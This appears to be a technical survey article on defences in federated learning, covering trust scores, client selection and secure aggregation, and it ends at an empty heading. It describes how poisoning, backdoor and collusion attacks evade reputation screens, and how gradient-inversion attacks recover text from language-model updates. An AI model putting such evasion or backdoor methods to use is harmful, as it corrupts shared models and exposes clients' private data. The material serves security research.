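# Trust-based client selection and secure aggregation as defences in federated learning

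## Federated learning, its attackers, and the claim to be tested

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on many parties' data without the parties sharing that data. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new version of the shared model, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, since photos and typed text are useful for training but private. Google later used federated learning in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its "Hey Siri" voice classifier, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

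The server cannot inspect the data behind the updates it combines into its model, so a client can send a corrupted update. Whoever runs the server may also try to infer private data from honest updates. Many system designs use two general measures against these threats. Trust-based selection gives each client a trust score, which estimates how far the server can rely on it to send honest updates, and uses the scores to decide which clients take part or how much weight each update gets. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no individual update. Some designs rely on these two measures to withstand every kind of attack, without a separate defence for each.

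### One round of federated averaging

The standard training algorithm is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. In each round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, splits them into small batches and makes several passes over them, adjusting the parameters after each batch so as to reduce the model's error. It ends with parameters of its own, $w_{t+1}^k$, and returns them. The server then averages what it receives, weighting each client by its number of examples:

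$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k,$$

where $S_t$ is the set of clients picked for the round. If $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ stands for client $k$'s update, the same step reads $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k (n_k/n)\,\Delta_k$. A hospital with 6,000 scans that trains alongside two hospitals with 2,000 each therefore has a weight of 0.6.

Plain averaging puts no limit on what one client can do. Suppose client $k$ wants the combined change to equal some vector $v$ and can guess what the others will send. It sends

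$$\Delta_k = \frac{n}{n_k}\Big(v - \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\Delta_j\Big),$$

and the average comes out at exactly $v$. A small $n_k$ only means that the client has to send a longer vector. McMahan and colleagues knew that clients might send corrupted updates and left the problem outside their study.

### Phones, hospitals and uneven data

"Cross-device" training runs across very many phones or sensors, and "cross-silo" training runs across a few organisations such as hospitals or banks. Avent and colleagues give typical figures for both.

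| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | up to 10 billion devices | 2 to 100 organisations |
| Availability | a fraction at any one time; 5% or more of those picked may drop out during a round | almost always available |
| Identity | no client identifiers | each client has a name or address |
| Repeat participation | probably one round per client | potentially every round |

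A typical cross-device model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds to train, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round. The last two rows of the table matter for trust because a score based on past behaviour only works if clients return under the same name. Hospitals do this, but phones mostly do not.

In both settings the clients' data differ. If the training examples were assigned to clients at random, the data would be IID (independent and identically distributed), and each client's average error would be an unbiased estimate of the error over the whole dataset. Real client data are non-IID, so a client's own error can be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the overall error. Alhawas and Rassam (2026), in *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, give the example of hospitals whose patients differ in demographics and medical conditions, and whose records differ in quality. Honest hospitals will then send quite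 different updates. This is a problem for defences that look for unusual updates, because a statistically unusual update need not be malicious (*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks*, 2026). Attackers can also exploit the differences between clients' data to manipulate the model, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025).

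Experimenters usually simulate non-IID data by cutting up a public dataset with the help of the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares. For each class of example (each digit, say, in a set of handwritten digits) they draw the clients' shares at random, and one parameter, $\alpha$, sets how uneven the shares tend to be. With $N$ clients the average share is $1/N$ and its variance is

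$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\frac{1}{N\alpha+1}.$$

With ten clients, the average client's share of a class is 0.1. At $\alpha = 100$ the standard deviation of that share is about 0.01, so all clients get nearly the same mix. At $\alpha = 0.3$ it is 0.15, which is larger than the average, so a few clients hold most of a class and many hold almost none of it. A defence that works at $\alpha = 100$ may fail at $\alpha = 0.3$, so a result reported without its $\alpha$ is hard to interpret.

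### What attackers want

A Byzantine client is one that may send any update, through fault or malice. The term does not specify the client's goal. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), for instance, assumes that up to half of the clients may be Byzantine and may try either to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model worse in general. Many papers use the term "Byzantine attacks" only for this kind. A client can use crude methods, such as reversing the sign of its update, multiplying it by ten, adding random noise, or training on deliberately wrong labels ("label flipping").

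A backdoor attacker wants the model to make mistakes on chosen inputs and work normally on everything else. In a network intrusion detector, the chosen inputs might be attack traffic that carries a certain pattern, which the model then classifies as harmless. A key objective of such an attack, as *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) points out, is to interfere as little as possible with the main task, because a model that plainly misbehaved would invite inspection.

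Experiments therefore need two measurements. Accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right, and a successful untargeted attack lowers it. Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. A model can have 97% accuracy and a 90% attack success rate, so readers can learn almost nothing about backdoors from accuracy alone. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) measured the attack success rate of a backdoor with ten clients, 30% of them malicious. The rate was 21.87% under plain averaging and 1.76% under FLTrust, which scores each update by how well its direction agrees with that of an update the server computes on its own small, clean dataset.

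Collusion, the third kind of attack, can serve two different goals. In poisoning collusion, clients coordinate their updates to corrupt the model. According to *XFED* (2026), attackers who coordinate get past robust defences more easily than attackers who each act alone. A single attacker can also coordinate many clients by running false identities, known as Sybils. *XFED*, whose own attack needs no collusion, argues that poisoning collusion is not a realistic threat in cross-silo training, because an intruder would have to break into several well-guarded hospitals or companies and coordinate them without anyone noticing. This argument is reasonable for outside intruders, but it is weaker for organisations that agree among themselves to cheat, and it does not apply to someone who registers many fake phones.

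In privacy collusion, the server and some clients pool information to recover another client's update. If the server holds the sum of ten updates and nine clients hand over theirs, it can subtract those nine to get the tenth. A server that controls who takes part can make this easier, and *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) describes such a "biased selection attack". Colluding clients can still train honestly, so their updates may contain nothing that a trust score could detect.

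A server and a client can also collude to poison the model. *ByzSFL* (2025) requires clients to prove cryptographically that they computed their aggregation weights correctly, but a server colluding with a client could accept that client's invalid proofs. The two kinds of collusion differ more in their goal than in who takes part.

Much therefore depends on what a design assumes about the server. Avent and colleagues distinguish "honest-but-curious" parties, who follow the protocol but study every message they receive, from malicious ones, who also tamper. A malicious client sees the shared model in the rounds it joins and can send anything it likes. A curious server sees every message that clients send it, in all rounds, but combines them correctly. In the threat model of *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, a malicious server may alter similarity scores, leave out or replace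 clients' contributions, or publish a total that does not match what it received. If the server also computes the trust scores, a malicious one can set them however it likes.

### Four kinds of measure

Trust-based selection and secure aggregation are two of four kinds of protection that papers often combine and sometimes run together.

Client selection determines which clients participate or how much weight each one gets. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) ranks candidates by a weighted sum of hardware (0.4), reputation (0.3), spare capacity (0.2) and low delay (0.1). If every term runs from 0 to 1, a well-equipped machine with no reputation can outrank a trusted machine with poor hardware. The paper describes this ranking as a first line of defence that complements robust aggregation, a more modest claim than some designs make. Reputation can also serve purposes other than defence. *VARS-FL* (2026)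 bases each client's reputation on how much its updates reduce the model's error on validation data, in order to choose clients that help the model generalise.

Secure aggregation protects the clients from the server. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) presents a design for hospital brain-wave recordings that lets the server reconstruct only the total of the clients' updates, provided that enough clients stay in the round and the parties do not collude. The paper excludes poisoning, backdoors and Byzantine-robust learning from its scope.

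A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a combination that a minority of bad updates cannot shift far. The trimmed mean, for example, discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging. An attack-specific defence instead looks for a feature expected of one particular attack. FoolsGold penalises clients whose updates are unusually similar, as would be expected of Sybils with a common purpose. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of backdoors in intrusion detection, groups both with FLTrust as defences against generic poisoning and reports that they do not stop strong targeted backdoors.

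### Two senses of "tolerance"

A paper may state that a system tolerates 40% malicious clients and mean either of two things. In the strong sense, there is a bound on the damage whatever the attackers send. One common form of the bound compares the output of the aggregation rule $A$ with the average honest update $\bar\Delta_H$:

$$\lVert A(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_m) - \bar\Delta_H \rVert \le c\,\sigma \quad \text{for every choice of the attackers' updates,}$$

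where $\sigma$ measures how far honest updates spread around their own average, and $c$ may depend on the share of attackers but not on what they send. For plain averaging no such $c$ exists, since one client can move the result anywhere. Even a rule that has one gives a looser guarantee as $\sigma$ grows, and non-IID data make $\sigma$ grow. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) goes further: the classical robust rules have guarantees under bounded adversaries and IID data, and fail in realistic conditions with non-IID data, collusion or carefully crafted updates. The bound also limits how far the parameters move in a round, which is not the same as limiting the attack success rate, because a backdoor may need only a small movement in the right direction.

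In the weak sense, tolerance means that the attacks tried so far did little harm. *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting* tests a fixed list of attacks, first with 30% of clients malicious and then with 40%. In the second set-up, some attackers multiply their updates by 30 instead of 10, and others flip 90% of their labels instead of half. This is a useful stress test, but the larger updates are also easier to spot, and a subtler attacker would avoid sending them.

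The two senses often appear together. *FedGreed* (2025), which picks updates by their error on a trusted dataset at the server, gives a bound on the gap between its model and the best achievable one under Byzantine attacks. It also reports robustness across "all considered attack types", including label flipping and Gaussian noise, with up to 80% of clients malicious. Unlike the experimental results, which cover only the attacks tested, the bound also applies to attacks not yet devised, as long as its assumptions hold.

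### The claim as an argument

Trust-based designs rest on an expectation that *Trust-Aware and Energy-Efficient Federated Learning for Secure Sensor Networks at the Edge* states directly: trust-weighted aggregation "can effectively mitigate the impact of unreliable or malicious participants". Rahmati and Rahmati (2026) give a more developed example in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, which proposes a system for industrial networks. The system selects and weights clients by reputation, clips oversized updates, adds noise for privacy, and hides individual updates behind masks that cancel in the sum. Its threat model includes backdoors and attackers who coordinate, but it has no component built for either. With 40% of clients sending reversed updates, accuracy stayed above 94%, against 52.3% for plain averaging. In a further test with 30%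 malicious clients, accuracy was between 94.3% and 95.9% under four attacks (two kinds of reversed update, label flipping and random noise). The test did not include backdoors, and the results table has no attack success rate, so the results show tolerance only in the weak sense, for untargeted attacks.

Spelled out, the reasoning that would justify such a design has four premises:

1. Trust scores separate attackers from honest clients.
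2. They still do so when attackers know how the scoring works.
3. Attackers who get through can do only limited damage.
4. The server can compute the scores while individual updates stay hidden.

Therefore a system with trust-based selection and secure aggregation needs no dedicated defence against Byzantine, backdoor or collusive attacks.

If one premise fails, the conclusion may still be true, but this argument no longer supports it. The premises can partly compensate for one another. Misjudging a few clients matters little if the third premise holds in the strong sense, but a great deal if one admitted client is enough to plant a backdoor.

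The first premise would be refuted if attackers' scores matched those of honest clients, or if the scores of honest clients with unusual data fell to the attackers' level. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) tests for this by comparing the average final reputation of the two groups. Under AutoDFL, one of the schemes tested, malicious clients kept reputations of up to about 0.85 with non-IID data and stealthy backdoors, while two other defences separated the groups well. The reputations came from a simulation that drew each client's reliability from the defence's measured detection rates, so they reflect the quality of the underlying detector. One scheme's failure counts only against that scheme. Refuting the premise as a whole would require every type of score to fail in this way under conditions found in real deployments.

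The decisive test of the second premise is an attacker who knows the scoring formula and shapes its updates to score well while still doing harm. A patient attacker may also succeed. Rahmati and Rahmati note that attackers who alternate between honest and malicious behaviour may get around an earlier reputation system. Experiments with attackers who follow a fixed script cannot test this premise, however many are run.

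The third premise fails if a few admitted clients, at the weights the system gives them, can reach a high attack success rate or ruin accuracy. *Federated Art Chase* provides one case that supports the premise. FLTrust gave all ten clients a positive score in every round, because most of each attacker's data were clean, yet the backdoor that got through was weakened. But the paper concludes that the defence substantially slows the backdoor without eliminating it, so the length of training matters as well as the final attack success rate.

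The fourth premise is that the two measures can run together. Mai, Yan and Pang (2024) point out in *RFLPA* that existing defences against poisoning analyse individual updates in the clear, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Rahmati and Rahmati's reputation formula, for example, compares each client's update with a trimmed mean of all the updates, but their server receives only masked updates. The premise would fail for any scoring method that needed the server to see individual updates, or that released scores revealing what the masks conceal. Mai and colleagues propose a framework meant to reconcile the two measures, so the premise needs only one method that keeps the updates hidden, scores clients accurately and runs on the resources real clients have.

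## How clients are scored and selected

A server can base a trust score on five kinds of evidence:

- how well a client's update agrees with one that the server computes on a root dataset, a small clean dataset of its own
- how much the update reduces the model's error on validation data
- how well the update agrees with the other clients' updates
- how the client behaved in earlier rounds
- who the client is, or what hardware it runs

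Most designs combine several of these. The choice affects whether the first two premises hold, because an attacker only has to look good on the evidence the server uses.

### Agreement with a root dataset

Cao, Fang and colleagues introduced FLTrust in 2021, and later designs still use it as a benchmark and a building block. In each round the server trains the current model on its root dataset and obtains an update of its own, $\Delta_0$. It scores client $k$ by the cosine of the angle between the client's update and $\Delta_0$. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point apart, and the server replaces negative values with zero:

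$$TS_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right).$$

The server then stretches or shrinks every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them by score:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_k TS_k\,\tilde\Delta_k}{\sum_k TS_k}, \qquad \tilde\Delta_k = \frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k.$$

Suppose $\Delta_0$ has length 2. An honest client whose update points 45 degrees away from it scores 0.71. An attacker who reverses its update and multiplies it by ten scores 0 and is excluded from the average. A more careful attacker sends an update of length 50 at 60 degrees to $\Delta_0$ and scores 0.5, but the server shrinks that update to length 2, so the extra length has no effect. If only the honest client and the careful attacker have positive scores, the attacker gets 41% of the weight.

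As long as one client has a positive score, the combined update is never longer than $\Delta_0$ and never points more than 90 degrees away from it, whatever the attackers send. Attackers can still influence the update within those limits. When many clients take part, an update at angle $\theta$ pushes the model at right angles to $\Delta_0$ by an amount proportional to $\cos\theta\,\sin\theta$. This push is largest at 45 degrees, where the attacker has the same score as the honest client in the example.

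*Cost-TrustFL* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same steps to clients spread over several cloud providers, with 100 reference examples for each cloud. It multiplies the FLTrust score by a reputation that carries over from round to round. Yang and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 30% of clients malicious. Removing the rescaling reduced accuracy from 86.7% to 81.5%, a bigger loss than from removing any other component. The reputation formula multiplies an update's agreement with the average update by the update's length, so a client can raise its reputation by sending a longer update. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such attackers may be more likely to be selected in later rounds, although the rescaling still limits the harm they do there.

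A root dataset also has to resemble the clients' data. Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, object that requiring a dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data violates the clients' privacy. In one of their experiments on CIFAR-10, 30% of clients colluded by adding small, carefully chosen noise to honest-looking updates. FLTrust reached 71.9% accuracy when all clients had the same mix of classes, but only 28.3% when the mix was very uneven. Plain averaging with no attackers reached 76.9% and 61.8% in the same two settings. When data are that uneven, an honest client's update can point far away from $\Delta_0$ and lose its weight, which gives the attackers' updates a larger share of the total.

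### Loss on validation data

A server with validation data can measure directly whether an update improves the model. *VARS-FL* does this for network intrusion detection. The server applies each client's update separately and records how far the validation loss $L$ falls, counting a rise as zero:

$$\delta_k = \max\big(0,\ L(w_t) - L(w_{t+1}^k)\big).$$

It divides $\delta_k$ by the largest value in the round to get a quality score $Q_k$ between 0 and 1, with a small positive minimum. The client's reputation is then

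$$R_k = \bar Q_k \,\log(1+p_k),$$

where $\bar Q_k$ averages the client's last five quality scores and $p_k$ counts the rounds in which it has taken part. The logarithm favours veterans. A client that has averaged 0.6 and taken part 20 times has a reputation of 1.83, while a client with a perfect score in both of its two rounds has only 1.10.

For the first 15 rounds, the server picks clients at random. After that, it gives seven of every ten places to the clients with the highest reputations and fills the other three at random from the rest to find useful newcomers. Reputation does not affect a client's weight in the average. With 100 clients, accuracy after 100 rounds averaged 81.9%, compared with 76.7% for purely random selection. Replacing a validation set of 110,407 examples with one of 2,250 changed accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point, so the server does not need much validation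 data.

*VARS-FL* assumes that all clients are honest, and its experiments included no attack. If ten of the 100 clients were attackers, the three random places would admit at least one of them in about 29% of rounds, even if none ever reached the top seven.

The results also show that an honest client can contribute little to the model. In one run, the share of examples from one traffic class that the model recognised fell from 0.90 under random selection to 0.79. Honest clients lost reputation when the model already classified their examples well, because they could not improve it much.

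The opposite error, giving an attacker a high score, is more dangerous. AutoDFL also scores clients by their effect on validation accuracy and loss, and its malicious clients kept high reputations in the simulation described earlier. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* tested AutoDFL against two backdoor attacks. With non-IID data, AutoDFL flagged between 39% and 54% of the malicious clients. With IID data, it flagged between 18% and 98%, depending on the dataset and the attack. Validation accuracy and loss on ordinary inputs are poor indicators of a backdoor.

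In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) examined whether the clients that contribute most to a model's accuracy also contribute most to its fairness between groups, its stability under random noise, and its resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Pejo trained models on census records, photographs and film reviews, with 4 or 20 clients and both IID and non-IID data, and repeated every experiment five times.

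Pejo used two methods to measure a client's contribution to each quality. The simpler one, leave-one-out, takes the quality $v$ of the model trained by all clients and subtracts its quality without client $k$:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_v(k) = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all except } k).$$

The other approximates the Shapley value, a game theory measure that averages the difference a client makes over every order in which the clients could join.

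Pejo scored clients with the Shapley-based method and obtained 32 rank correlations between their accuracy scores and their scores for another quality. Of these, 21 were between −0.1 and 0.1, so the rankings were nearly unrelated. The 11 stronger correlations all came from experiments with four clients, where rankings are so short that chance has a large effect. Leave-one-out gave stronger correlations, many of them negative. With 20 clients and non-IID photographs, the correlation between accuracy and resistance to adversarial examples was −0.55, so the clients that helped accuracy most tended to help resistance least.

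Pejo concludes that performance scores are poor proxies for a client's trustworthiness, meaning the client's contribution to the model's fairness and robustness. This is a reason not to treat a performance score as a general measure of a client's merit. However, all the clients in the study were honest, so it did not test whether such scores expose attackers. The AutoDFL results are more direct evidence on that point.

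### Agreement with the other clients

A server without clean data can compare the clients with one another. In *Trust-Aware and Energy-Efficient Federated Learning for Secure Sensor Networks at the Edge*, the server first takes the parameter-by-parameter median of all updates as a provisional reference. It then recomputes the reference from the clients that had enough trust in the previous round, and blends the result with the previous reference to prevent abrupt changes. A client's new trust score is a weighted average of its old score and the cosine between its update and this reference. The score is partly circular because trusted clients determine the reference, so attackers who earned trust early would influence how the server scores every client.

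*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* is a 2026 design for open systems in which clients sign up for paid training tasks. It calls its reputation "data-free" because the server needs no validation data. In each round the server

1. replaces each update with a weighted average of itself and its nearest neighbours, which smooths out isolated updates;
2. applies Multi-Krum, a robust aggregation rule that keeps the updates lying closest to the others;
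3. sets $a_k = 1$ for each client whose update it kept and $a_k = 0$ for the rest;
4. measures how far each update lies from the others, and expresses this as a deviation $z_k$ from the median client.

It combines the last two results into a score for the round and folds that score into a running reputation:

$$C_k = \alpha\,\sigma(-z_k/\tau) + (1-\alpha)\,a_k, \qquad R_k^{t} = \beta_t R_k^{t-1} + (1-\beta_t)\,C_k.$$

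Here $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tau$ sets how sharply it does so, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_t$ are weights between 0 and 1. (This $\alpha$ is not the Dirichlet parameter.) Reputation also feeds back into the first step, where neighbours with better reputations count for more over time.

In effect, the reputation estimates how often a client gets past the robust aggregation rule, so it cannot be more accurate than that rule. With 20 clients, six of them malicious, the rule flagged 96% to 99% of attackers under the same two backdoor attacks that AutoDFL often missed, but it also flagged 22% to 26% of honest clients. In a test with no attackers, it rejected 19% of honest clients. As the number of clients rose from 20 to 100, the share of attackers flagged fell from 96% to 86%.

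### Past behaviour, identity and hardware

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) builds a client's reputation from three components. The first compares the client's update with a running average of its own earlier updates, on the assumption that a sudden change of direction may mean that someone has taken over the client. The second is based on how far the update lies from the current round's average. Its score is 1 up to a threshold distance of 2.5 and then decays, reaching 0.37 at 4.5. The third combines how regularly the client takes part (weight 0.7) with how steady its response times are (weight 0.3).

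Each component misses some attackers. A client that pushes in the same wrong direction from the first round is consistent with its own past, and if it also responds promptly and regularly, it gets the full score for participation. Only the distance component can then detect it. FLARE partly compensates by recomputing the components' weights in every round, favouring whichever component best separates suspected clients from the rest.

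A client's reputation starts at 0.5, rises by 0.05 after a round of apparently good behaviour and falls by 0.15 after a suspicious one. Younesi and colleagues intend the larger penalty to stop attackers from alternating between good and bad behaviour. But by this rule alone, a client that attacks in fewer than a quarter of its rounds still gains reputation overall, even if the server detects every attack.

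The experiments used 100 clients. With 20% of them malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 87.0% and 89.4% under four attacks: flipped labels, random noise, enlarged updates, and alternation between honest and malicious rounds. It fell to 29.3% under ALIE ("a little is enough"), in which colluding attackers estimate the spread of honest updates and keep their own within it. ALIE defeats the distance component in particular, because its updates are not unusually far from the average. Another table in the paper lists the 29.3% as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Younesi and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

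*OpenCLAW-Nexus*, a system that trains without a central server, keeps a simpler record. After each round, at least three other clients test whether a client's update improved accuracy on a public validation set, and they decide by majority vote. The system keeps a running count of favourable votes, $a$, and of unfavourable ones, $b$. Both start at 1 and shrink by 5% every round so that old evidence fades. The client's reputation is

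$$r = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

A newcomer therefore starts at 0.5, and over time $r$ approaches the share of rounds in which the client passes the test. In a trial where 20% of clients were unreliable, reputations took about 50 rounds to separate. Honest clients ended above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. The unreliable clients sent bad updates only 40% of the time, so with accurate votes the formula would have put them near 0.6, not below 0.40. The separation may therefore be less clear in other deployments.

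Each client in *OpenCLAW-Nexus* also has a cryptographic key pair and an identifier derived from the public key. The key proves that two messages come from the same holder, but not who the holder is, and one person can generate any number of keys. The system therefore bars new identities from coordinating aggregation and from the most important votes for 100 cycles, but lets them take part in training.

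The system checks clients' claims about their hardware with occasional challenges, such as a ten-second benchmark of the graphics processor. Passing shows that a machine is fast, but it is no evidence that the client is honest. The crowdsourced design described above may require collateral instead, so that each additional identity costs money. In cross-silo training, a contract with a named hospital has a similar effect, because the hospital cannot easily return under a new name after misbehaving.

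### Before training and after it

When the server selects clients before training, it can use only their history, identity and hardware. When it filters or weights updates after training, it can also use the update each client has just sent. Only filtering or weighting after training can stop a client with a good record from doing damage in the round when it turns malicious.

| Design | Choosing clients before training | Use of the current update before it enters the model |
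|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | none | rescales it and weights it by agreement with the root dataset |
| *VARS-FL* | seven of ten places by reputation | none |
| Younesi and colleagues | by reputation from the previous round | weights or excludes it |
| *OpenCLAW-Nexus* | by hardware, load, delay and reputation | none individually; clients vote on the combined model |
| *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* | by reputation from earlier tasks | filters it by agreement with other updates |
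| Wan and colleagues | by overall and recent record | rejects or repairs it |

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* weights updates by reputation when it combines them, but it uses the reputations from before the round and evaluates individual updates only afterwards. A trusted client's first malicious update therefore enters the average at full weight. The remaining safeguard is the vote on the combined model, which may not detect a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact.

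Wan and colleagues make selection the first of four modules. The others reject updates that are suspiciously similar to one another, reject outliers, and repair updates that appear slightly distorted. For each client the server counts how many updates the filters have accepted ($B$) and rejected ($M$), both overall and over the last ten rounds in which the client took part. It takes whichever record is worse and draws the client's selection probability from a Beta distribution, a distribution over values between 0 and 1:

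$$p_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+B,\ 1+M), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{1+B}{2+B+M}.$$

The server scores clients on their recent record, so a client cannot rely for long on trust it earned early. For example, suppose a client has 90 accepted and 10 rejected updates overall, but only two accepted among the last ten. Its average selection probability is 0.25, compared with the 0.89 its overall record would give.

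Wan and colleagues note that this selection rule depends entirely on the filters' results. If the filters repeatedly accept an attacker's updates, the attacker's record improves and the server selects it more often. The team also tested how much each module contributes, using CIFAR-10 with 15 of 50 clients malicious. Removing selection lowered accuracy by between 0.57 and 3.37 percentage points across four attacks. Removing the outlier filter lowered it by up to 10.5 points, and removing the similarity filter by up to 4.85. Selection had a small effect partly because the filters caught many of the attackers it would have kept out. No test used selection alone, so the results don't show how far it can replace the other three modules.

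A client's history also takes time to build. Wan and colleagues let every client take part in the first ten rounds, and *VARS-FL* selects clients at random for the first 15. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* picked 100 of 200 available clients in each of the 50 rounds it needed, so the average client took part about 25 times. At 100 phones per round, a server would need 2,500 rounds to select each of 10,000 phones 25 times.

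Secure aggregation affects selection before training as well as filtering after it. Selection doesn't use the current update, but most of the client history it relies on consists of past assessments of individual updates. If the server never sees these updates, it can score clients only on attendance, response times, identity and hardware, none of which reveals what a client sent.

### A ranking that a fast attacker can win

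*OpenCLAW-Nexus* ranks candidates by a weighted sum, so good hardware can make up for a bad reputation. The comparison below uses three imaginary clients. Each quantity ranges from 0 to 1, and its weight is in brackets.

| Client | Capability (0.4) | Spare capacity (0.2) | Low latency (0.1) | Reputation (0.3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, idle attacker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Fully reputable, average machine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
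| Fast, idle newcomer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

The attacker scores 0.05 higher than the reputable client, and would score higher still if it could re-enter under a new key. The designers would have to raise the weight of reputation above one third, keeping the other three weights in proportion, for the reputable client to outscore the known attacker, and above one half for it to outscore the re-entered one. In their tests, a weight of 0.3 gave the highest share of successful rounds, because higher values penalised newcomers too much. Those tests involved unreliable clients, not attackers who rent fast machines in order to be chosen.

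Reputation-based weighting partly solves this problem. Each update's weight is proportional to $n_k r_k$, the client's number of training examples times its reputation, so an attacker with zero reputation contributes nothing even when the system selects it. The newcomer, with a reputation of 0.5, still has 59% of the weight of an established client with a reputation of 0.85 and the same number of examples. It can gain more weight by exaggerating $n_k$, because clients can report any dataset size they like, as Wan and colleagues point out.

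Ranking clients made rounds more likely to succeed, but reputation accounted for less than half of the improvement. In a test where 20% of candidates were unreliable, 91.9% of rounds succeeded with the full ranking, against about 83% with ranking by capability alone and 71.8% with random selection. A round counted as successful if it finished on time with enough updates, won approval in the vote and did not reduce validation accuracy. These figures are consistent with using selection as a first line of defence alongside others, as the four-pronged defence does.

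Yang and colleagues make a similar trade-off by ranking clients by reputation divided by the resources needed to transfer their updates. If one client needs a tenth of the resources another does, it needs only a tenth of the reputation to rank equally.

### What a screen achieves over many rounds

Suppose a system has 10,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, and draws 100 at random for each round. The probability that a round includes at least one attacker is about

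$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Now suppose that a screen removes 90% of the attackers and 5% of the honest clients before training starts. It excludes 90 attackers and 495 honest clients, so about 85% of the clients it turns away are honest. Ten attackers and 9,405 honest clients remain, and the probability for each round falls to

$$1 - \left(\frac{9405}{9415}\right)^{100} \approx 0.10.$$

This is a large improvement in any single round, but over 100 rounds the server has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of never drawing an attacker. Even if a much better screen left only one attacker in the pool, the server would have about a 66% chance of drawing that attacker at least once in 100 rounds. Over 500 rounds, the low end of the range that the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives for cross-device training, the chance exceeds 99%.

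The screen cuts the expected number of malicious updates in 100 rounds from 100 to about 11. That may be enough against an attack that has to push the model repeatedly over many rounds, but it mostly just delays an attack that needs only one well-timed update.

A second barrier helps if its errors differ from those of the first. If a filter after training caught 90% of the remaining malicious updates, independently of the screen, about one would get through in 100 rounds. But the two are not independent when the screen relies on the filter's past results, as in the four-pronged defence. In that case, the attackers who pass the screen are mostly those whose updates the filter has already missed, and it is likely to miss them again.

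## What secure aggregation hides and what it lets through

An update can reveal much of the client's training data. A language model, for example, has a row of input parameters for every token (a word or part of a word), and in many models training changes only the rows of tokens that occur in the client's text. A server that sees the update can therefore tell which words the client used. *AEGIS* (2026) lists these rows as one of three places in an update that leak text, and reports that current attacks recover tokens almost exactly and within seconds.

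The attention layers leak as well. Let $Z$ be a matrix whose $T$ rows represent the tokens in a client's batch, each as a vector of length $d$. An attention layer multiplies $Z$ by a parameter matrix $W$ to get $Q = ZW$, and the derivative of the training loss $L$ with respect to $W$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}.$$

Every column of this derivative is a weighted sum of the $T$ token vectors. If $T$ is well below $d$, these sums lie in a small subspace of the $d$-dimensional space, so the server can test a candidate word by checking whether its vector lies in that subspace. Noise in the update makes this yes-or-no test unreliable. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) instead search for the vectors closest to the subspace. They tested the attack on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a language model with about four billion parameters, taking the role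 of a server that follows the protocol but studies what it receives. With random noise of standard deviation up to 0.001 in the update, the reconstructions still scored above 70% on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share. An earlier attack that used the yes-or-no test recovered almost nothing under the same kind of noise.

One response is to alter the update before it leaves the client. *AEGIS* masks the parts of the update that leak, and token recovery fell to near zero in tests on 11 models. Secure aggregation leaves the update intact and hides it among the updates of other clients.

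### Masks that cancel

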